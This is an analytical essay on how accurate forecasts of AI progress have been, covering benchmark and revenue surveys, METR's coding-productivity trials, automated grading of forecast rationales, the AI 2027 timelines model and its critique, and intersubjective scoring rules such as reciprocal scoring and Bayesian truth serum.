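For SWE-bench Verified, respondents who expected high scores gave better reasons. They said that coding problems suit reasoning models, that companies tune their models for this test because they advertise the results, and that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is past its slow start. Epoch AI thinks these reasons were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. However, if companies improve most on the tests they advertise, scores should have risen more slowly on Cybench, which got less publicity, but they rose much faster.

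Many respondents assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. People who forecast very high public concern, above 5%, expected AI to disrupt jobs and worry people about safety. Companies replacing workers with AI on that scale would be paying AI developers a great deal, so expecting such job disruption implies high revenue as well as high concern.

The next table compares these reasons with five of the results. "High" and "low" mean above and below the median forecast or, for the risk ratings, more and less likely to rise than the median respondent thought. Where respondents did not apply a reason to a question themselves, the entry is an inference from that reason.

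| Reason | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | Risk ratings | Revenue | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models suit tasks with checkable answers | High: right | High: wrong | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Companies tune models for tests they advertise | Low: wrong | High: wrong | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Companies will play down dangerous skills | Low: wrong | Silent | Low: wrong | Silent | Silent |
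| Revenue grows two or three times a year | Silent | Silent | Silent | Low: wrong | Silent |
| AI will disrupt jobs and alarm the public | Silent | Silent | Silent | High: right | High: wrong |
| Bare rule: always above the median | High: right | High: wrong | High: right | High: right | High: wrong |

No reason did better than the bare rule, which was right three times out of five. This is a harsh way to grade the arguments about SWE-bench Verified, since the score did rise a lot and they were wrong only about how much. But scores rose on every benchmark in the survey, so a forecast that the score would rise was very unlikely to be wrong.

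Something duller accounts for part of the errors on Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and revenue. Respondents seem to have started from a published figure and added a customary amount of growth, and the starting figures were off:

- The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Adding the 27 points that the median respondent expected to 45% gives 72%, which halves the error.
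- On SWE-bench Verified, many people started from o3's reported 72%. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that score, because it came from the best of five attempts, and the record under their rules was 62%. Going from 72% to 88% is a gain of 16 points, and the same gain from 62% gives 78%, close to the actual 80.9%.
- The revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the better figure, still well short of $30.4 billion.

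Unlike the bare rule, this explanation correctly predicts errors in both directions. It also suggests that respondents' explanations for the pace of progress influenced their numbers less than the starting figures did.

Better arithmetic would have improved the revenue forecasts even without a better baseline. According to the survey page, OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or about 3.4 times a year. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3 times a year. Extending each company's growth separately to December 2025 gives about $18 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic, a total of nearly $25 billion. Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Of those who gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, only 58% gave one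 that did, compared with between 77% and 87% for most of the benchmarks.

Ajeya Cotra, whose timelines model forecast a billion-dollar training run for 2025, came third in the survey. Scoring her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, too high on public concern and far too low on revenue, at about $17 billion. Her errors therefore didn't all go in one direction, although her benchmark forecasts alone might have suggested that they did. She first thought she had missed on revenue because she misread the question as asking for total sales in 2025. Those came to about $17 billion, so on that reading her forecast would have been excellent. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. That figure was annualised, so her answer was too, and she dropped the explanation.

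### Short and long timelines

In a survey that asked for forecasts about the following year, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, against 0.059 for the others (higher is better). The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The results are therefore not evidence that optimism about AI reflected insight.

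The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped to run the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent was about right on the benchmarks and expected human-level AI by 2030, which "would naively indicate" that such AI is on schedule for 2030. The inference is naive because respondents who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate on the benchmarks, so the same argument would put it on schedule for their dates too. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark forecasts and timelines can diverge because some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring human-level AI much closer.

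The AI Futures Project's own staff are a more interesting test, since critics might suspect them of forecasting high on everything. The three who shared their results came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than the median, and on public concern, where they expected slower change. The bare rule would have got public concern wrong. But each did worst on a question where he had forecast too much progress, SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two. Staff could choose whether to share their names, so those who did badly may have stayed anonymous.

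### What experts expected of AI coding tools

In the tournament, different specialists forecast AI and climate technology. A 2025 METR trial is easier to interpret in that respect, because people who work on AI made forecasts about AI and were much too optimistic. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which typically took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

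Before each task, the programmers estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and on average they expected AI to save 24% of their time. The researchers also described the experiment and the projects in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. The economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning specialists 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

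The programmers in METR's trial are the closest thing to a rival group, and the economists and machine learning experts both forecast worse than the programmers because they expected more of AI. The two expert groups gave nearly the same answer, so knowing about machine learning made no difference. Their forecasts were most likely based on the research available at the time. Peng and colleagues had found a 56% speed-up on a programming task, and Paradis and colleagues had found one of 21%. Peng's task was to write a very simple web server, a common exercise that probably resembled examples in the AI's training data. Someone who believed that AI is good at coding, and that programmers would therefore finish sooner with it, would have correctly predicted rising scores on SWE-bench Verified but wrongly predicted a large time saving in METR's trial.

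One trial of 16 people is limited evidence, and METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. Later data support that caution. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten of the programmers came from the original trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more).

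METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. So by 2026 AI was probably saving experienced programmers time. That doesn't make the experts' forecasts correct, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

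Later measurements either rely on people's own estimates or measure something else. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought that AI made them about three times as fast and raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, when the original trial was recording a slowdown, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times, though the people and the measure were different. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew how wrong the trial's participants had been. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

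### When a bottleneck is a fair excuse

A forecaster can be right about a mechanism and still miss because something else holds up the result. For example, someone who forecast a surge in new software because AI would speed up coding was right that coding would speed up, but the surge did not follow. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' output of software rose by less. Where firms used AI agents, Chen and Stratton traced the gap to code review, the stage at which colleagues check new code. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern in another study, in which programmers with AI wrote much more code but the amount of software they released rose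 by less.

That defence is fair because the step the forecaster described did happen, and because anyone can measure review times separately. It doesn't work for METR's trial. Becker and colleagues found only a minor difference in the time programmers spent after review with and without AI, and the slowdown happened mostly while they were writing the code. The researchers found signs of other obstacles. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code. But if a forecast assumes that AI is good at coding, unreliable AI code contradicts that assumption and isn't a bottleneck somewhere else.

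Familiarity is a more plausible excuse. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. If familiarity explains the slowdown, AI should help more on newer and smaller projects. The new recruits in METR's second experiment had more such projects than the original programmers, but their measured time saving was 4%, against 18% for the original programmers. The intervals overlap and the samples are skewed, so this result neither supports nor refutes the excuse.

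An excuse is also much weaker if the forecaster could have seen the obstacle coming. Costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time an industry's total production doubles, and a column in CleanTechnica (2025) argues that forecasters applied this too generously to hydrogen plants. Only the electrolyser, the machine that splits water, is new. The rest of the plant is mature equipment whose cost falls much more slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the electrolyser makes up half the cost of a plant and gets 18% cheaper with each doubling, while everything else gets 5% cheaper. After three doublings the electrolyser costs 55% of what it did and the rest 86%, so the whole plant costs about 70%. A forecaster who applied 18% to the whole plant would have expected 55%. Since most of the equipment was already mature by 2020, someone forecasting in 2022 could have allowed for this. If electrolysers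 did get cheaper, the forecaster may have been right about them, but that doesn't make the forecast for the whole plant a good one.

Slow code review is also consistent with such a forecaster being right on the other questions. A program rather than a colleague marks the answers on SWE-bench Verified, so slow reviews would delay software releases without lowering scores. A forecaster who wrote in 2024 that AI would code well but that people would struggle to check its work would have been right about both, and would have disagreed with the bare rule about software releases.

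Forecasters can cite bottlenecks only to excuse forecasts that were too high. Those whose forecasts were too low can cite an unforeseen breakthrough, and that excuse deserves the same scrutiny. Survey respondents who gave low FrontierMath forecasts in early December 2024 could fairly cite o3, which had a public date and a published score. If o3 explains their error, people who knew about it should have forecast better. On FrontierMath they did, though their forecasts were about ten points too high.

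## Grading the reasoning without looking at the outcome

Forecasts about 2030 won't resolve for years, and we learn only slowly about the factors that will determine the outcomes. Someone who has to decide now which forecasters to trust may have little evidence besides their written rationales. If the rationale behind a well-reasoned forecast reads differently from the one behind a lucky guess, a careful grader should be able to tell them apart before the outcome is known.

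### Ratings by readers

In the last season of its 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament, the Good Judgment Project had forecasters on one platform grade rationales written on another. After they had forecast a question, it showed them the rationales as tips, without the probabilities. They rated each tip from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful) against a checklist from the project's training, which recommended comparing a case with similar past ones, using statistics and allowing for unlikely events. They could then revise their forecasts, so the questions were still open and the outcomes couldn't influence the ratings.

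Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 5,190 of these rationales, each with at least three ratings. They measured a forecast's accuracy by how far its Brier score beat that of the median of up to 11 forecasts made just before it. The correlation between average rating and accuracy was only .07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores are bell-shaped, the better-rated of two forecasts picked at random is the more accurate roughly 52% of the time.

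The ratings followed length much more closely. Their correlation with the square root of the word count was .62, so the longer of two rationales had the higher rating about 71% of the time. Length had almost no relationship with accuracy (−.03). Readers also gave high ratings to rationales full of facts, which did tend to go with better forecasts, but they gave facts more weight than the results justified. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a poor forecast in the same sample. Readers also often disagreed with each other, although they were using the same checklist. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was .33.

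Ratings become more useful when each forecaster has many of them. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating had a correlation of .40 with accuracy over the season. Readers also did better in a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which they rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. Those ratings had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, but they were still more strongly correlated with length (.53). Some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress, such as Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027*, are very long and full of figures, so readers would probably rate them highly whether or not the reasoning was sound.

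### Explanation Quality Markers

Researchers have been trying to automate this grading for about a decade. Early studies counted words from psychological dictionaries, measured how easy a text was to read, or scored its emotional tone. These measures provided some useful information, but most weren't based on a theory of good reasoning. In 2022, Karvetski and others trained a program to recognise when forecasters compared the question with a class of similar past cases. Forecasters who did this more often were more accurate.

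Large language models made it possible to look for many habits at once. Karvetski and colleagues listed and briefly described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. For example, "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view, and "Inside View" means analysing only the case at hand and ignoring precedent. Before scoring the full sample, they recorded whether they expected each pattern to go with better or worse forecasts.

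They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the forecast and the rationale, and asked it to score each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The sample was 55,463 forecasts from the same 2011 to 2015 tournament, and the median rationale was 35 words long. The scoring cost about $400. They combined the scores into one number using LASSO, a type of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. It kept 19 patterns for judging single forecasts and 20 for judging forecasters.

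For single forecasts, the largest positive weight went to a probability that matched the reasons given, and the largest negative weights went to extreme confidence and to citing only evidence for a favoured outcome. For forecasters, attention to timing also counted in their favour, while oversimplifying and taking the inside view counted against them. Of the 36 patterns with a clear relationship to forecasters' accuracy, 34 had the direction the researchers had expected.

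The table gives correlations with accuracy from four separate comparisons.

| Comparison | Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2011–2015 sample | Older text methods | .06 | .39 |
| Whole 2011–2015 sample | Markers | .19 | .51 |
| Rationales with reader ratings | Readers | .07 | .40 |
| Rationales with reader ratings | Markers | .23 | .50 |
| One season to the next | Previous-season accuracy | .13 | .70 |
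| One season to the next | Markers | .16 | .55 |
| New questions, resolved in 2025 | Readers | .19 | .33 |
| New questions, resolved in 2025 | Markers | .16 | .46 |

The figures for single forecasts are low because luck affects every outcome. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this noise. By the rough conversion above, a correlation of .51 means that when two forecasters are compared, the one with the better score is also the more accurate about two-thirds of the time.

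The markers did better than the readers in the original tournament, but the comparison was partly unfair because GPT-4o saw the probability and the readers didn't. The pattern with the most weight was a match between the probability and the reasons, which the readers couldn't check.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from the Forecasting Research Institute's later experiment. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations fell only a little, to .16 and .46.

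The markers are more useful for spotting weak reasoning than for spotting the best. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, those in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's on average. In the third-lowest group the gap was 0.04, and it narrowed slowly after that. A low score is therefore a reasonable warning about a forecast, but a very good score predicts only slightly better accuracy than a good one.

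### Whether the markers detect luck

Lucky forecasters are easiest to catch when they have no real reasons for their forecasts. Suppose someone gave a high forecast for MATH in 2022 and wrote only that AI always beats expectations. GPT-4o would probably mark this reasoning as oversimplified and ignoring precedent, which would give it a poor score. If the markers' weights came from other questions, the forecast's later success could not raise that score. The markers are therefore useful when AI is progressing quickly, because past accuracy on AI is then a poor guide.

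Forecasters who give reasons that don't explain their success are much harder to catch, because the scoring doesn't check whether claims are true. The team in the 2022 tournament that said training costs had been stuck near $10 million cited two named AI systems with similar costs. That argument counts as concrete, factual and statistical under the descriptions of the patterns, so it would probably have scored well. Only checking each claim against the evidence would have shown that it was false. Similarly, in Gettier's example, Smith's belief about Jones's Ford was well argued, and a grader who saw only the argument would have given it full marks.

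The markers may also miss the reasoning that matters most for forecasting AI. Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so the published weights don't cover them. Two of them were breaking a question into parts and estimating each, and testing how much the answer depends on an assumption. Both are rare in a 35-word note about North Korea, but anyone estimating the cost of the largest training run in 2030 needs them.

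### Fitting the weights to AI questions

One remedy is to estimate new weights from resolved AI questions. But nearly all of those questions come from a period of fast progress, so the regression would give positive weight to whatever optimists tend to write, whether or not it reflects good judgment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the crowd gives each of many AI milestones a 30% chance, while forecasters whose rationales mention that AI keeps surprising everyone give each one 60%. When a milestone is reached, the crowd's Brier score is 0.49 and theirs is 0.16, a gain of 0.33. When it isn't, the scores are 0.09 and 0.36, a loss of 0.27. If AI reaches 90% of the milestones, these forecasters beat the crowd by an average of 0.27, and mentioning surprise gets a large positive weight. If AI reaches 30% of them, as the crowd expected, the same forecasters with the same rationales do worse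 than the crowd by an average of 0.09, and mentioning surprise gets a negative weight.

Some of the sixty patterns, such as adjusting a probability upwards or downwards, would make this worse because they record the direction of a forecast. Karvetski and colleagues expected upward adjustment to be associated with worse forecasts, but even in their tournament it was associated with slightly better forecasters (.15). In a period of fast AI progress, it could easily become one of the strongest patterns.

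There are several ways to avoid this:

- Leave out the patterns that record direction.
- Include questions on which progress was slow or disappointing, such as the cost of hydrogen or METR's 2025 trial of coding tools, in roughly equal numbers.
- Subtract each forecaster's average lean before measuring accuracy. Someone who is 30 points above the crowd on every question then has nothing left to be rewarded for. Someone who is 30 points above it on six questions and 10 below on four has an average lean of 14 points, and the regression can ask whether the remaining differences were in the right places.
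- Test the weights on a different subject or a slower period. A test on later questions from the same fast period would not expose the problem, because optimism would keep paying off.

The simplest method may be to add a point for each pattern that researchers expected to help and subtract one for each they expected to hurt, without fitting weights. Of the 50 patterns that Karvetski and colleagues kept, 80% went in the expected direction. This score would probably predict accuracy less well than fitted weights do, but a run of surprising benchmark results could not distort it.

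### The AI 2027 timelines model

Checking a rationale for good habits takes much less work than working through its argument. When a forecaster publishes a full model, critics can examine each assumption and run the code. The AI Futures Project published one with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines model forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

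The model's first method forecast when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. The second, which drew most of the criticism, extended a trend in METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, where they timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The standard horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, a lower bar than the 80% in the panel's survey.

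The central dispute was whether horizons grow exponentially, with each doubling taking the same time, or "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The project gave superexponential growth a 45% probability. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, or about a year of work. That is 11 doublings away, which would take 55 months under exponential growth and less under superexponential growth.

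| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Months to a 2,048-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 55 |
| 5% | 43 |
| 10% | 34 |
| 15% | 28 |

A few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell which row is right. Three doublings take 15 months in the first row and about 13.5 in the third, and uncertainty about a single model's horizon can be much larger than that difference.

The starting horizon also matters less on the superexponential curves. In the 10% row, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite after about four years wherever it starts. If the initial horizon were one minute instead of one hour, which is about six doublings lower, the exponential forecast would be 30 months later but the 10% forecast only seven months later. A forecaster who chooses the 10% curve has therefore determined much of the forecast before considering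 how capable AI is now.

### The critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. titotal argued that the superexponential curve had little empirical or theoretical support, that the project had chosen its form arbitrarily, and that many different curves fit the past data about equally well. titotal also reported that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, and that a graph the project had circulated did not show a typical run of the model, and concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model.

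The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but defended the curve. It argued mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. It also argued that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own errors, so learning to do one long task helps with many others.

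The first argument is valid, but it only shows that the curve must bend at some point if such an AI ever arrives. The model needed it to bend soon, at horizons of days or weeks. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted that the argument is much stronger for very long horizons than for the step from one day to ten. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends using such forecasts, describes setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

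The project found that a bug in its code was largely to blame for the poor fit to past data. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fitted the past much better and the exponential version fitted it worse. The project admitted that this was lucky, since it had not run the check before publishing. By Worrall's standard the improved fit is still evidence for the model, because nobody had chosen the curve to produce it, but the evidence is weak because the model's starting horizon and growth rate came from the same short series.

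The most important result of the exchange was a change in the forecast. Fixing the bug titotal found, which no reader's rating or marker score could have revealed, moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Together with other corrections and improvements, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

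More broadly, the project defended its model as the "least bad" one available and said the alternative was intuition. The comparison with intuition is reasonable, but the best of several models can still be bad, which is Mayo's complaint about Bayes factors. A better justification for publishing the model in detail is that it let critics find the mistakes. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

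How strictly to judge the model depends on its purpose. If it is meant to show that 2027 is possible, a rough fit is enough. If readers are to treat August 2027 as the most likely date, the choice of curve needs evidence, and there was very little in 2025.

By August 2026 the project agreed with part of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon a fully automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. The project had started using other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

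### What faster time horizons do and do not vindicate

METR estimated early on that time horizons were doubling every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

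This was faster than some people who expected rapid progress had assumed. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

The growth supports the project's expectation that horizons would keep rising fast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had already found that horizons for 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph. So a grader's verdict depends on whether they treat the model or the graph as the forecast. titotal had been right to object to the graph. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was at about 65% of the forecast pace, and a later update raised that estimate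 to 75%.

The growth is much weaker evidence for the superexponential curve. A doubling time that falls from seven months to under four could mean that each doubling is shorter than the last, or that growth switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR revised its estimates in January 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The November figure is about the same, but growth should have sped up noticeably in between if each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last. The comparison fits a single switch better, though it is rough, because METR changed its tasks and an estimate averaged over a long period can hide a recent change.

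The same essay suggests a cause for such a switch. Since about 2024, AI companies have spent much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. This spending could grow very fast while it was a small part of companies' budgets, but not once it is a large part. The essay therefore predicts that growth in horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If this explanation is right, the *AI 2027* model forecast the fast growth correctly but left out the main cause.

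Other evidence also suggests that AI is improving faster on tasks with checkable answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

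Part of the earlier growth may also come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, and a trend fitted across that range would exaggerate how fast AI was improving. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then.

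The measurements are too uncertain to support strong conclusions about any single model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too low. But the range around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

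Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by about four months.

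The trend also doesn't show what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate in April from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the November rate of growth, a 27-hour horizon would reach one year of work, or 2,000 hours, in about 22 months (autumn 2028). He also required 80% success, which would take longer to reach. The original median of August 2027 therefore depended on progress faster than the November rate.

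One source the model did list was AI speeding up AI research. METR looked for this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

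That is the best evidence so far for the scenario's mechanism, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. AI's help also can't explain much of the faster growth in horizons, which began around 2024. One of Lifland and colleagues' calculations puts the speed-up due to AI at only 1.2 times even in May 2026, whereas the doubling time has roughly halved.

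The finding also surprised the people who had named the mechanism. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their improved model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

If a superhuman coder arrives in the autumn of 2027, the original median will look excellent and the corrected one will look two years late. But fixing the bug alone would have moved the original date to about May 2028. If we test for luck by asking whether correcting a mistake would spoil the prediction, the original date would have been right partly by luck. The corrected model would not have done badly, since it still gave 2027 a substantial chance.

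In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that the benchmark trend is much of a guide to real work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task that AI completes there 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one for Google, and the *AI 2027* scenario's were more than 100 times longer than both. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. But gaps this large are hard to explain away entirely, and they concern the step from long benchmark tasks to real research, which METR's trend could never test.

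The explanations of the faster growth lead to different predictions for 2027. If spending on reinforcement learning was the cause, the doubling time should lengthen again as that spending levels off. If growth is superexponential and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time should fall from 3.6 months to about 2.6 after three more doublings. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should also speed up on tasks without checkable answers, and the effect should be largest at the companies that use AI most heavily in their research.

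## Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other

Besides judging the written reasons behind a forecast, researchers can score the number itself before anyone knows the outcome, by comparing it with what other forecasters think. They call these scores intersubjective measures and mainly use them for questions such as human extinction by 2100, where nobody can wait for the answer. The measures could also help with AI benchmarks, because a period of fast progress can't inflate a score that doesn't depend on the outcome.

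### Proxy scoring, reciprocal scoring and truth serum

The proxy score is the squared gap between a person's forecast and the crowd's:

proxy score = (p − c)²

Here p is the person's probability and c is the crowd's, usually some kind of average. This score is the Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, so lower is better. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, trace it to a 2017 paper by Jens Witkowski and others.

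If the crowd's forecast c were the true probability, a forecaster who answered p would have an expected Brier score of c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which simplifies to (p − c)² + c(1 − c). The first term is the proxy score, and the second is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the proxy score would rank people exactly as their expected Brier scores do. This ranking still tends to hold over many questions if the crowd's errors average out to zero. But if the crowd is always 10 points too low, the best proxy scores go to people who are also 10 points too low.

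In reciprocal scoring, organisers split forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast:

reciprocal score = (r − m)²

Here r is the person's prediction of the other group's median, and m is the actual median. The proxy score measures how close someone's opinions are to the crowd's, and the reciprocal score measures how well someone can predict others' opinions. A person who is almost alone in expecting rapid AI progress will get a bad proxy score but could get an excellent reciprocal score.

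In 1936 Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes was criticising investors, but the obvious worry about paying forecasters to predict each other is that they too will set aside their own judgement.

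Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets around part of the problem by asking people both for their own answer and for an estimate of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Another part of the score rewards accurate estimates. In an invented example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction was that 75% would. "Yes" scores log(0.65/0.75), or about −0.14, and "no" scores log(0.35/0.25), or about 0.34. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others get it wrong, while people who get it wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them, so the right answer is more popular than predicted. An informed minority can therefore outscore the majority under Bayesian truth serum, whereas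 a proxy score would penalise it.

### Why predicting others might lead to honest forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that under the right conditions, the best way to predict other good forecasters is to work out the truth. In its example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise.

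Each of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody gains by changing their answer. If Bob expects the others to say 0, he loses the prize by saying 500 million. The forecasters could win every time without thinking about pandemics.

Karger and colleagues rule this out with some further assumptions:

- Anna always does the serious work.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster does, though they needn't know who.
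- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Everyone believes that all who do the serious work will arrive at the same number.

Bob then knows that somebody will say 500 million, so he can win only by doing the work to find that number himself. The same argument applies to any number of forecasters.

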